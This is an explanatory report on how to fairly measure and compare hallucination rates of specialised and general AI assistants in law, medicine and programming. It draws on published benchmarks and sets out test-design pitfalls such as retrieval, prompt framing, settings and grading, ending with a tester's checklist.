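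Such errors are common in court filings too. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, or 42%, someone cited a real authority for a proposition it didn't support. The tracker covers all kinds of AI tools, so this isn't a rate for legal products, but many errors would remain even if the tools stopped inventing cases.

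Magesh and colleagues also looked for the causes of each hallucination by comparing the products' answers with the documents their searches had returned. More than one cause could apply to the same response, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Contributing cause, as a share of hallucinated responses | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
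| The source didn't apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned wrongly | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

These shares are easier to compare as numbers of responses. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 34 of the 202 questions and Westlaw's tool on about 67. Poor searches contributed to roughly 16 of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 13 of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to about 10 and 41. Almost all of the difference between the products came from what the model did with the documents it found, so a better database would have done little to close the gap.

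Many of the reasoning errors were elementary. Westlaw's tool reported that the Supreme Court had decided in Robers v. United States that returning collateral counts as returning part of a fraudulent loan, when the court had held the opposite. In another answer, the tool presented a company's announcement about its customers' intellectual property as a ruling by the court, although the passage it cited made clear that the company was speaking. A better model might avoid such mistakes without a change to the database.

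Searching for legal documents also requires legal understanding. One question asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Because the question mentioned a motion to dismiss, Ask Practical Law AI found documents about such motions in bankruptcy and patent cases. The real issue was negligence, which a lawyer would have recognised before searching.

A safeguard can make an error harder to find. Westlaw marks cases that are no longer good law with a red flag, and its AI tool didn't appear to cite flagged cases. But it sometimes repeated a rule from one of them without a citation, so the reader saw overruled law stated confidently, with no source to check. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote the text first and added citations afterwards, leaving out the flagged cases.

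A model should abstain if the search misses the right document, but Demir's experiment suggests that general models often don't. He gave six of them a passage from a court opinion and several descriptions of what a cited case had decided. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, every description was wrong, and the models could choose an option saying so. They picked a wrong description in 38% to 86% of these items, depending on the model. Demir didn't test legal products, and the models did little or no reasoning before they answered. But the task resembles what happens when a search returns cases with similar wording and misses the relevant one.

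A second model can catch some of these errors. Demir also tested models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Accepting the best general model's answer only when one of these models agreed halved the number of wrong citations. But a person then has to review the cases where the models disagree, including some that the general model got right.

Vendors can also check citations after the model has written its answer. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested automatic checkers on legal briefs with planted errors. As Williams summarises the results, the checkers reliably found cases that don't exist and names that don't match, but did not reliably find misrepresentations of what a real case says. The most sensitive checker found 83% of the errors, but more than half of the citations it flagged were correct. A lawyer using it would still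 have to read the flagged cases to find out which citations were wrong.

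## What must be held constant in a fair comparison?

A comparison between a specialist product and a general assistant can show which system a user should choose, or whether specialisation is the reason one of them hallucinates less. A hospital buying an assistant only needs to know which system to choose. A developer deciding whether to pay for medical fine-tuning needs to know whether specialisation is the cause, and so does a hospital that could connect its own guidelines to a cheap general model instead of buying a specialist product.

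To compare products, the tester should use each system as customers get it, with its own database, search, instructions and settings. The questions, grading standard and test dates must be the same for every system. To test whether design purpose causes a difference, the tester should compare two systems that differ in only one layer. Li and Liu came close by comparing a general model with copies of it that they had fine-tuned on financial texts.

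### Separating the training from the database

Suppose a tester runs general and specialised weights, each with and without retrieval, on the same medical questions. The invented figures below give the share of all responses that contain a hallucination.

| | Closed-book | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| General weights | 40% | 18% |
| Specialised weights | 38% | 16% |

Retrieval lowers the hallucination rate by 22 percentage points with either set of weights, and specialisation lowers it by 2 points with or without retrieval. The vendor sells the specialised weights with retrieval, at 16%. If it compares this product with a closed-book general chatbot, at 40%, it can truthfully advertise a 24-point improvement, although specialised training accounts for only 2 of those points. A customer whose general assistant can already search the same documents would gain only 2 points by switching.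 The 2024 legal study also used a closed-book baseline, GPT-4, so its comparison has the same problem.

In real systems, the effects often don't add up as neatly as in this example. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 and its medical derivative MedGemma, each with and without retrieval, on 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Both models have 4 billion weights. Retrieval supplied up to three passages from explanations written for a different set of exam questions.

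*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) compared larger versions of the same two models, each with 27 billion weights. The models had to write the conclusions of 81 published meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. They worked either from the title alone or with the abstracts of the pooled studies. Three other language models scored the conclusions from 0 to 5.

| Test | General, closed-book | General, with retrieval | Medical, closed-book | Medical, with retrieval |
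|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct exam answers (Buskila) | 46.4% | 47.3% | 53.3% | 51.4% |
| Quality of conclusions, 0–5 (Ha and colleagues) | 1.77 | 2.58 | 2.17 | 2.72 |

In Buskila's test, medical training helped and retrieval made no clear difference. Adding the separate gains from retrieval (0.9 points) and training (6.8 points) to the general model's score would predict 54.1% for the medical model with retrieval. It scored 51.4%, so a tester who ran only three of the four combinations couldn't safely calculate the fourth score.

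In the test by Ha and colleagues, the medical model's lead shrank from 0.40 to 0.14 when both models were given the right abstracts. They conclude that retrieval largely cancels out the benefit of medical training. But the lead was 0.31 when the models had to search a collection of 25,000 abstracts and received five per query. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the study doesn't show how much of the lead would remain in a product with an ordinary search engine.

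Retrieval can reverse the ranking of a general and a specialised model. *A Generalizable Framework for Building Executable Domain-Specific LLMs under Data Scarcity* (2026) compares DeepSeek V3, a general model, with TCADGPT, which was trained for semiconductor simulation. Without retrieval, TCADGPT's accuracy was 85.6% and DeepSeek V3's was 50%. Adding retrieval lowered TCADGPT's accuracy to 64% and raised DeepSeek V3's to 67%. The researchers suspect that the search returned too much irrelevant text for a model already trained on the subject.

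None of these three studies measured hallucination directly, so they don't establish whether specialised training or retrieval reduces it more. But they show why a tester should report the effect of specialisation both with and without retrieval. The figure with retrieval is the relevant one for a product that always searches before it answers.

Even a careful design may change more than the tester intended. Both of Buskila's models had been compressed to run on small computers, and a third party had prepared the medical version. He notes that compression can shift accuracy by a few points and may not affect both models equally.

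### The effect of web search on hallucination

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured hallucination in two leading models of late 2025, with and without web search. Each conversation had three turns, and another language model wrote the user's follow-up questions. The researchers told the models to cite a source for their factual claims. For law, research and medicine, they sampled up to five claims from each answer, and a grading program looked up the cited sources, reading the full text where it could. For programming, they instead counted how many responses contained a nonexistent package, function or installation command.

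| Hallucination rate | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, closed-book | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, closed-book | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

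On average, search halved Opus's hallucination rate and lowered GPT-5.2's by about 16 points. Effects of this size could easily hide a modest benefit from specialised training. GPT-5.2 had the lower average rate without search, but Opus had the lower average with it. Search did not help GPT-5.2 on law or Opus on programming, where the small increases in hallucination rate could be chance.

HalluHard ran two checks on each claim. The reference check failed when the grading program couldn't find the cited source or its details didn't match, so some failures were real sources cited with incorrect details. Subtracting all the reference failures from the overall rate leaves the rate of claims that cited a real source that didn't support them. The table shows this rate for the research questions.

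| Share of sampled claims, research questions | Reference missing or misdescribed | Real reference, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, closed-book | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, closed-book | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, web search | 6.4% | 46.2% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models. It also halved Opus's rate of unsupported claims but left GPT-5.2's almost unchanged. Fan and colleagues point out that the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found. This probably explains part of the difference, because GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, many of which are available mainly as PDFs, while Opus relied more on encyclopaedias.

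"With web search" was therefore not the same condition for both models, because each used its own developer's search tool. That is acceptable for the product question, since customers also get that tool. For the cause question, the tester should run one search and give both models the same documents in the same order. The documents also need to be correct, because a good model with an inaccurate database can easily score lower than a worse model with an accurate one. When Ha and colleagues reversed the factual claims in the abstracts, all seven models they tested, including the medical one, scored between 0.98 and 1.19 out of 5.

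The follow-up questions weren't constant either. The model playing the user based them on the conversation so far, so two assistants that gave different first answers were asked different questions afterwards. On law, research and medicine, hallucination rates also rose as conversations went on, partly because models repeated their earlier mistakes. For a paired comparison of conversations, a tester should write the follow-up questions in advance, or compare the systems on the first answer only.

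### Where the questions come from

The choice of questions can affect the hallucination rate more than the choice of model. Churilov gave five models the same programming prompts from four sets. Two sets came from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other for help, and a language model wrote the other two. The table gives the share of package names that didn't exist.

| | Stack Overflow, set 1 | Stack Overflow, set 2 | AI-written, set 1 | AI-written, set 2 |
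|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.03% | 3.46% | 3.79% | 4.19% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.52% | 1.82% | 5.37% | 6.28% |
| All five models | 2.28% | 3.10% | 4.79% | 5.44% |

The best and worst models differed by 1.4 percentage points across all prompts, while the easiest and hardest prompt sets differed by 3.2 points across all models. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate of the five models on both Stack Overflow sets, but it tied for the highest on one AI-written set and had the highest on the other. A vendor could therefore make it look like the best or the worst model by choosing the prompts. Some of this variation may reflect its many refusals, since the prompts it answered weren't necessarily typical of each set.

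Programming language also mattered. Every model invented more Python packages than JavaScript ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Python but worse on JavaScript. A company that works mainly in one language should test models in that language.

Churilov suggests that AI-written prompts are less like the text the models learned from, and that hallucination rates on Stack Overflow questions understate the rates in actual use. The claim about actual use follows only if real requests are at least as unusual as the AI-written ones, which nobody checked. For the product question, it is safer to draw questions at random from real user requests, with personal details removed. The tester should do this before seeing any answers and without help from the vendors.

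Another weakness of public question sets is that models may have trained on them. Churilov's prompts had been public for over a year when he used them. A specialised model is particularly likely to have trained on well-known tests in its field, and it would then score well on them without being more reliable on new questions.

### Questions inside and outside the field

A specialist product's users won't always stay within its field. A doctor may ask a clinical assistant about insurance rules or the statistics in an article. The tester should include questions from outside the field and report those results separately.

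Suppose a specialist product hallucinates on 10% of questions inside its field and 30% of those outside it, while a general assistant hallucinates on 14% of both. If *x* is the share of questions from outside the field, the specialist's overall rate is 10% + 20% × *x*, which is below 14% only if fewer than one in five questions come from outside the field. A hospital can estimate *x* from its own records, but a vendor who tests only clinical questions is in effect assuming that *x* is zero.

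Questions from outside the field also help identify why a specialised model hallucinates less than its base model. If the improvement appears only inside the field, training on the field's texts has probably helped. If the improvement is the same size everywhere, the developer may simply have trained the model to abstain more often, which doesn't require any medical or legal text.

Fields differ in difficulty, so a specialised assistant's 10% hallucination rate on cardiology can't be compared with a general assistant's 14% on tax law. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that the rate at which models hallucinated academic references was 26.6% for language processing and AI, 39.4% for biomedical research, 41.8% for climate and environmental science, and 50.1% for structural engineering. This is probably because AI researchers publish mostly in the open, while structural engineers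 publish mainly in subscription journals that models have seen less of. Both systems must answer every question in each subject, and the tester should compare them within each subject before combining the results.

### Questions without an answer

Some questions in each group should have no answer, because a system that finds existing facts well may also invent missing ones. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) tested 35 openly released models on questions about documents he supplied. Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air got 90% and 91% correct when asked about facts in the documents, so they would have scored about equal on a test with only answerable questions. When he asked about things the documents didn't contain, Llama invented an answer 49.5% of the time and GLM only 3.4%.

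Roig generated both kinds of question automatically, using a method he describes in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2025). A program first fills a database with invented facts, such as the landlord, tenant, rent and dates of each lease. It then writes the leases from templates, without a language model. Because the database holds every fact, the program can look up the answer to each question and identify the questions that have none. Some of these unanswerable questions are about a person or company that appears nowhere in the documents, and others are about a clause that a particular lease leaves out. The program can produce new leases and questions at any time, so no model can have memorised them.

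The method holds the facts constant, which real documents rarely allow, but invented leases are tidier than real ones. According to Roig, a system that fails on these documents will fail on real ones, but one that passes may still fail on real ones. A law firm could use such a test to rule out bad products and then test the rest on its own files.

Closed-book tests should mix made-up things with obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues asked models about nonexistent artworks and research papers, as well as real artworks by little-known artists and real papers with few citations. The models abstained more often on the made-up items and hallucinated more on the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that an obscure paper appears in the training text just enough to encourage a guess. A test that used only made-up items would then make every model look more cautious than it is.

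Unanswerable questions can also contain a false premise or leave out necessary information, such as the patient's age in a question about a dose. The tester should decide in advance what counts as a good response to each one and report the results separately from those for answerable questions. If the two sets are combined, the overall ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of how many unanswerable questions to include.

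### Context length, temperature and reasoning

Context length is the amount of text a model has to process at once. Roig tested models with documents totalling 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. The best model at 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5, invented answers to 1.2% of the questions about things missing from the documents, and its rate rose to 3.2% at 128,000. All 11 models he tested at 200,000 tokens had rates of at least 10%.

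The effect varied greatly between models, as two of them show. The figures are the lowest rates that each model reached at any temperature.

| Invented answers to questions about missing things | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |

A tester who used only short documents would call these models equal. A legal tool's search may pass its model a few short excerpts, while someone using a general assistant may paste in a whole case file. If the legal tool then fabricates less, the reason could be the shorter text. To test whether design purpose affects fabrication, the tester should give both models the same text. To compare the products, the tester should supply documents of the length that users really have and let each product handle them in its own way.

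Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. Roig compared four temperatures and found that zero gave the fewest fabrications in 47% of his 90 combinations of model, context length and hardware. If temperature made no difference, zero would come out best in only about 25% of them. His figures therefore give no reason to avoid zero, although he argues from them that it can increase hallucination for most models.

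At a temperature of zero, some models also got stuck repeating themselves, especially with long documents. With 128,000 tokens of text, Llama 3.1 8B failed to finish 14% of its responses at a temperature of zero, compared with 2% at a temperature of one. The tester needs a rule for scoring unfinished responses, because they are neither correct answers nor abstentions.

Temperature usually has little effect on the result. In HalluHard, Opus 4.5 had average hallucination rates of 60.0% at temperature zero and 59.6% at temperature one. The amount of reasoning can matter much more. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with reasoning switched off, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three of its settings. Depending on the setting, a tester could report that the two models were about equally reliable or that GPT-5.2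 was ahead by 19 percentage points.

To compare products as people use them, the tester should leave settings at their defaults unless most users change them. To find out whether design purpose affects hallucination, the tester must use matching settings, and should ideally repeat the test at a second reasoning level to check that the result holds. The same applies to system prompts and to the wording of the questions, which the next section covers.

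### Model versions and test dates

General models improve so quickly that an outdated baseline can make a specialised model look better than it is. OpenAI replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.2 between August and December 2025, and the average hallucination rate in HalluHard fell from 71.8% to 58.8% with reasoning switched off. A vendor that tested its new product in December against the August model would have used a baseline 13 points worse than the current one. The comparison should use the version available to customers on the day of the test, unless testing whether design purpose affects hallucination requires a specialised model's own base model, however old.

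A product name doesn't identify a version. Churilov requested DeepSeek's model under the general name "deepseek-chat", which at the time nominally meant V3.2. Some responses from the same period carried the identifier of a different model, V4 Flash, so he can't be sure that V3.2 produced all of his DeepSeek results. The tester should request a dated version where the provider offers one, and save the identifier returned with every response.

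The software that runs a model can also affect the result. In Roig's study, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated 14.4% of the time on one group of machines and 6.4% on another, with the same documents, prompts and temperature. The other models behaved almost identically on both. He suspects the cause was the software, which was about two months older on the first group. A fair comparison of a specialised model with its base model should use the same installation for both.

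Testing one system in March and the other in June is risky even if neither changes, because the correct answers may change in between. In April 2026, Churilov's models invented 25 package names that other people had registered as real packages by November. He counted them as hallucinations because the packages didn't exist when the models named them. His earlier versions had relied on old package lists and so wrongly counted 161 names as invented, although the packages already existed. In law and medicine, a new judgment or guideline can also change the correct answer. Both systems should answer each question within a few hours of each other, and the reference answers should be correct for that day.

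### Answer length

The tester also has to control for answer length or measure it. Fan and colleagues controlled for it by sampling at most five claims from each answer. Writing more then doesn't change a model's rate per claim, unless the additional claims are easier or harder than the rest.

Sampling doesn't show how many false claims a reader would see. On the legal questions, Opus cited 734 different references at the low reasoning setting and 1,073 at the high one. Its error rate per claim hardly changed, so a reader of the longer answers at the high setting would probably have seen more errors in total. For the product question, the tester should report the typical number of claims per answer alongside the error rate.

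For testing whether design purpose affects hallucination, it is simpler to give both models the same length limit, such as about 150 words per answer. The limit should leave room for a complete answer. Otherwise, the test will mainly measure which model is better at leaving things out.

### Products that outsiders can't take apart

Most commercial products don't let a tester change one layer at a time. The vendor may not name the underlying model, and customers usually can't remove the product's system prompt or switch off its database. The tester can then still compare how often the products hallucinate, but can't determine what causes any difference without the vendor's help.

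If the vendor names the base model, a tester can partly solve this problem by giving that model the documents the product cited and comparing the answers. A large remaining difference would suggest that something other than those documents matters, such as training or instructions. However, the product may have used documents it didn't cite, and its search may have improved through the same specialised training the tester wants to measure. The vendor could resolve this more easily by running its own product with the base model swapped in and publishing the results.

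Access also affects which systems appear in a comparison. Fan and colleagues tested Gemini only without web search because their grading program couldn't open the links it returned, and they tested the openly released models without search because the services that ran them didn't offer it. Roig tested no closed models. Vendors can keep their products out by refusing access or withdrawing before publication. A report should name the missing systems and say why they are missing, since the best system tested may not be the best on the market.

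Developers often offer one version of an assistant to the public and another to programmers, with different instructions and search settings. HalluHard used the programmers' versions, so its rates don't necessarily apply to someone using ChatGPT in a browser. To compare the products themselves, the tester should buy an ordinary subscription and use the same interface as other customers. This also prevents a vendor from supplying a version specially prepared for the test.

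### A checklist for the tester

1. Write down whether the test is meant to answer the product question or the cause question.
2. Choose the systems. For the product question, include a current general assistant with its search switched on. For the cause question, use a specialised model and its own base model.
3. Draw the questions before seeing any answers, preferably from real requests. Divide them into groups inside and outside the field, and include unanswerable questions in each.
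4. Settle retrieval. Let each product use its own search, or give both models identical documents. If possible, run all four combinations of weights and retrieval.
5. Fix the settings. Use the defaults for products, and the same context length, temperature, reasoning level and system prompt for models.
6. Choose a length limit, or decide how many claims to sample from each answer.
7. Decide how to treat refusals, unfinished responses and technical failures, and publish the plan.
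8. Put each question to both systems on the same day, in a new conversation. Save the full response, the time and the version identifier.
9. Grade both systems by the same rules, against reference answers that were correct on that day.
10. Publish the counts for each group of questions, and name any system that was left out.

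## How much does the wording of the prompt change the result?

Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's results when the same question is worded or formatted differently. It complicates comparisons even when the models, documents and settings are fixed, because a wording that suits one assistant may not suit another. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024) point out in *POSIX* that announcements of widely used models often contain no analysis of prompt sensitivity.

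### Four ways to change a prompt

The format of a prompt can affect a model's test score even if the model invents nothing. Suppose a tester asks which trials have compared two blood-pressure drugs. The tester could write "QUESTION:" in capitals before the question, or number the answer options instead of lettering them. The meaning stays the same, but the model receives different tokens and so computes different probabilities for its answer. With an unfamiliar layout, a model may repeat the options or ramble instead of choosing one.

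Testers who paraphrase a prompt can easily change its meaning without intending to. "Which trials have compared these drugs?" implies that such trials exist, whereas "Have any trials compared these drugs?" can be answered "no". If none exist, a model is probably more likely to invent one when given the first wording.

Framing gives the request a context or adds an assumption to it. The user may mention a deadline, or say that a senior colleague asked for the information. Neither detail changes the facts, but either may make a finished answer seem more welcome than an objection. A false premise puts more pressure on the model. If the user asks for a summary of a 2019 trial that never took place, the model has to contradict the user to avoid a hallucination.

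Standing instructions apply to every question in a conversation. "Be brief" leaves less room for false claims, but the model may also omit caveats to save space. "Say if you are unsure" allows the model to abstain, while an instruction not to hedge, like the one in the 2024 legal study, discourages it. But Jha and colleagues' two small models rarely abstained before further training, even though the prompt told them to answer only if certain. The researchers didn't test the models without that instruction, so its effect is unknown.

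### Programming requests that can't be met

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 openly released models 270 programming requests that were impossible to fulfil as written. The requests involved software packages that don't exist, mathematically impossible algorithms, or contradictory conditions. The models hallucinated in 54% of their responses and refused in 31%. In the other 15%, they gave a sound answer, for example by correcting a misspelled package name.

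The researchers also wrote 91 solvable requests that differed from impossible ones by a small edit, such as a real package name in place of an invented one. The models hallucinated in 5% of their 1,547 responses to these requests and wrongly refused in only one. A false premise therefore seems to raise the hallucination rate about tenfold. The comparison is approximate because there were only about a third as many solvable requests as impossible ones.

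One user was "on a deadline" and wanted to load settings with dotenv-vault-lite, a JavaScript package that doesn't exist. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models hallucinated on this request.

Dasu and colleagues used ten everyday frames and gave each request one of them. The table shows six.

| Frame | Number of requests | Hallucination rate | 95% interval |
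|---|---|---|---|
| An example for internal documentation | 23 | 64% | 52–76% |
| Part of modernising a service | 26 | 63% | 51–75% |
| "My tech lead asked me to..." | 29 | 56% | 47–65% |
| "I'm on a deadline..." | 24 | 52% | 42–62% |
| "Quick question..." | 30 | 44% | 33–54% |
| "I'm learning..." | 32 | 43% | 32–53% |

Deadlines and authority made little difference, since both rates are close to the overall 54%. The documentation frame, which presents the request as routine work, had a rate 21 percentage points higher than the two question frames (95% interval 8 to 34 points). Dasu and colleagues suggest that models are less likely to object when a request sounds like work that someone has already approved.

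The evidence for this is weak, because no request appeared in more than one frame. The documentation frame may have received harder requests, although the order of the frames stayed the same after the researchers adjusted for the type of request. They also chose the contrast from ten frames after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate a gap. To isolate the effect of framing, a tester should put every request in every frame.

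In the same study, the identity of the prompt explained 34% of the variance in outcomes, and the identity of the model only 15%. Each of the 4,590 responses to impossible requests can be scored 1 if it contains a hallucination and 0 if it doesn't. The variance is the average squared distance of these scores from the overall hallucination rate. Here it is 0.54 × 0.46, or about 0.25. Replacing each score with the average for its prompt leaves 34% of that variance, while replacing it with the average for its model leaves 15%. The standard deviation of hallucination rates was therefore about 29 percentage points across prompts and about 19 across models.

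Nearly all of the 34% comes from what the user wanted, not how the request was worded. Each prompt combined a particular request with one of ten frames, and the published rates for those frames imply that framing accounts for only about 2% of the variance. With so few requests per frame, chance alone would produce roughly half of that 2%. The models hallucinated on 94% of requests for nonexistent JavaScript packages from the npm registry, but on only 14% of requests that misspelled a real package's name. The choice of requests will therefore usually affect a comparison more than how they are framed.

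### Requests for academic references

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* also varied the framing of the request, asking ten models for either the most important papers on a topic or the key papers behind recent advances from 2020 to 2025. The models hallucinated 55.0% of references when asked for important papers and 74.1% when asked for recent ones. All ten did worse on recent papers, by 12 to 24 percentage points.

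The two prompts call for different papers, so they differ in more than wording. A famous article appears in many other texts, so a model has had more chances to learn its title and authors. The study's result fits this explanation, but it doesn't show that rewording a request for the same papers changes a model's answer.

The paper compares the effects of subject and framing with Cramér's V, a measure of how strongly two classifications are related. It is 0 if knowing a reference's group gives no information about whether it is hallucinated, and 1 if it settles the matter. The calculation starts from χ² (chi-squared), which measures how far the observed counts depart from those expected if the two classifications were unrelated. When one of them has only two categories, as here, the formula is

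V = √(χ²/*n*)

where *n* is the number of references. For subject, χ² is 2,603.5 and *n* is 69,557, which gives V = 0.193. For framing, χ² is 917.6 and the reported V is 0.115. The choice of model has a V of 0.236. On these figures, subject matters more than framing, and the model matters more than either.

The V for framing is probably too low. Across all references, 42% counted as hallucinated, but the rates for important and recent papers are both higher, so the framing comparison can't have included every reference. It probably left out prompts that gave the models a list of real papers to choose from. For two groups of about equal size with rates of 55.0% and 74.1%, V would be about 0.20, slightly above the V for subject. The study therefore doesn't establish whether framing or subject matters more.

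The paper's rates also overstate fabrication. A program flagged a reference as hallucinated if it couldn't confirm the details in any of three databases. By the paper's classification, 58% of the flagged references were probably real papers that narrowly missed the threshold for a match, and only 6% resembled nothing in the databases.

The standing instructions in this study told the models to cite only papers they were confident exist, but also to list at least eight. A model that is confident of only three papers can't do both. GPT-5-mini produced 3,555 references, about half as many as most of the others, and had the lowest hallucination rate, at 11.4%. The paper suggests that its developer may have trained it to cite only when confident, even if that meant a shorter list.

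Another 3,030 prompts told the models to explain the same topics and explicitly not to cite papers, and none of the responses contained a formal reference. The paper concludes that prompts induce models to invent references, which they don't do spontaneously. But the result shows only that the models followed this instruction, not what they do when a user neither asks for references nor forbids them.

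### Medical models against their own base models

If two models work best with different prompts, the choice of a single prompt for both can determine which scores higher. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) drew attention to this in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. Later researchers summarise their work as showing that the best format for one model is rarely the best for another.

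Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, designed a comparison that takes this into account. They compared ten medical language models with the general models from which other developers had made them. Both models in a pair had the same architecture and size, so the medical training was the only difference. The study also included two pairs of models that process images. It is a good pattern for testing the effect of specialisation, in four steps:

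1. For each set of questions, the researchers generated ten prompt formats at random and added one they had written themselves. They also drew ten sets of three solved examples to put before the question, which gave 110 possible combinations.
2. They tried the combinations on up to 500 validation questions, kept separate from the final test, and chose the most accurate one for each model independently. If a medical model's developer recommended a format, they kept it and searched only for the best examples.
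3. Both models in a pair then answered the same test questions, each with its own prompt.
4. To allow for chance, the researchers drew a new set of questions from the test at random, with repeats allowed, until it was as large as the original. They calculated the difference in accuracy on that set and repeated the process 10,000 times. If the middle 95% of the differences lay entirely above or below zero, one model had won. Otherwise, the pair had tied.

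This last procedure is called a bootstrap. It shows how much the difference might change with another sample of similar questions.

On questions about clinical notes, with three examples in the prompt, the medical models won 8 of 30 comparisons (26.7%), tied 5 (16.7%) and lost 17 (56.7%). The comparisons covered ten pairs of models on three sets of questions. Two of the sets ask what an abbreviation in a note means, so they cover only a small part of clinical work. On questions about medical knowledge, the medical models won 12.4% of 89 comparisons, tied 49.4% and lost 38.2%. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) reported almost the same figures for knowledge questions in an earlier version of the study, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*.

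Medical training did help when the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on the task. The medical models then won 53.8% of the knowledge comparisons and lost none, though their average lead was only 1.6 percentage points. On clinical notes, 90.7% of the comparisons were ties.

The results changed sharply when the researchers chose the best prompt for the medical model and used it for the general one too. In 11 knowledge comparisons with three examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel-70B, a medical version of Llama 2, had won none and lost four. When Llama 2 was given Clinical-Camel's best prompt, Clinical-Camel won six and lost none. For one set of questions, the main difference between the two models' best prompts, apart from the choice of examples, was that Clinical-Camel's used "\*\*Question\*\*=" and Llama 2's used "### Question:".

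Many developers of medical models had also left out the significance test. The next table shows the results when a tester makes both mistakes with prompts that contain no solved examples.

| Questions | Wins for medical models: each model's best prompt, with significance test | Wins for medical models: medical model's prompt for both, without significance test |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 9.0% | 74.2% |
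| Clinical notes | 28.0% | 60.0% |
| Medical images | 6.3% | 62.5% |

Part of the increase comes from counting even a tiny lead as a win, without a significance test to check whether it could be due to chance. But a vendor could easily make both mistakes without meaning to mislead anyone, for example if its staff spent months improving the prompt for their own model and then ran the general model with the same prompt because that looked fair.

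The study measures accuracy, not fabrication. The models chose from listed answers, so they couldn't invent a trial or a drug, and a wrong choice may have come from poor reading or reasoning. The models also date from 2023 and 2024. The results cast doubt on whether further medical training reliably improves a model, but they don't show whether medical models fabricate less than their base models.

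To study fabrication in the same way, a tester would need open questions and a different rule for choosing prompts. The tester could choose by net score, since choosing the prompt with the lowest hallucination rate would favour wordings that make a model decline almost everything.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from rigid grading

Some of the reported sensitivity may come from how answers are graded. A program that compares words gives "Fifty years" only half marks if the reference answer is "50 years". If one prompt leads a model to write numbers as words and another leads it to use digits, the same answer gets different scores. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much reported prompt sensitivity comes from grading problems like this.

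In one study, researchers gave seven models questions from six tests, using 12 prompt templates for each test. The conventional way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options, without using its written answer. With this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on one science test ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model judged whether the written answers matched the reference, the standard deviation fell to about half a percentage point.

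The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the second method, but this must be an error, because 12 results that span 17 points have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points. The reported standard deviation of about half a point is probably right, since a check with a different judging model gave a similar figure.

The ranking of models also became steadier. Hua and colleagues measured how closely the rankings agreed from one template to another, where 1 means the same order every time. For the four openly released models, agreement rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on the science test and from 0.15 to only 0.50 on GPQA, a harder science test. The paper also reports 0.90 for GPQA, but that figure includes three commercial models, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.15.

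Jeong and colleagues' data offer an independent check. In their main results, a program searched the model's output for an exact match. They also ran a version in which the models could produce only an option's letter, so no model could lose a point for bad formatting. The table shows the medical models' results with three examples in the prompt.

| Questions | Free answers: won / tied / lost | Option letters only: won / tied / lost |
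|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 12.4% / 49.4% / 38.2% | 11.2% / 74.2% / 14.6% |
| Clinical notes | 26.7% / 16.7% / 56.7% | 33.3% / 23.3% / 43.3% |

After the change of grading, more than half of the medical models' losses on knowledge questions disappeared, which suggests that many of these models had lost because they answered in the wrong form. This weakens the claim that medical training makes models worse. But their share of wins on knowledge questions didn't rise, and on clinical notes they still lost more often than they won, so the results still support the conclusion that medical training brings no consistent benefit.

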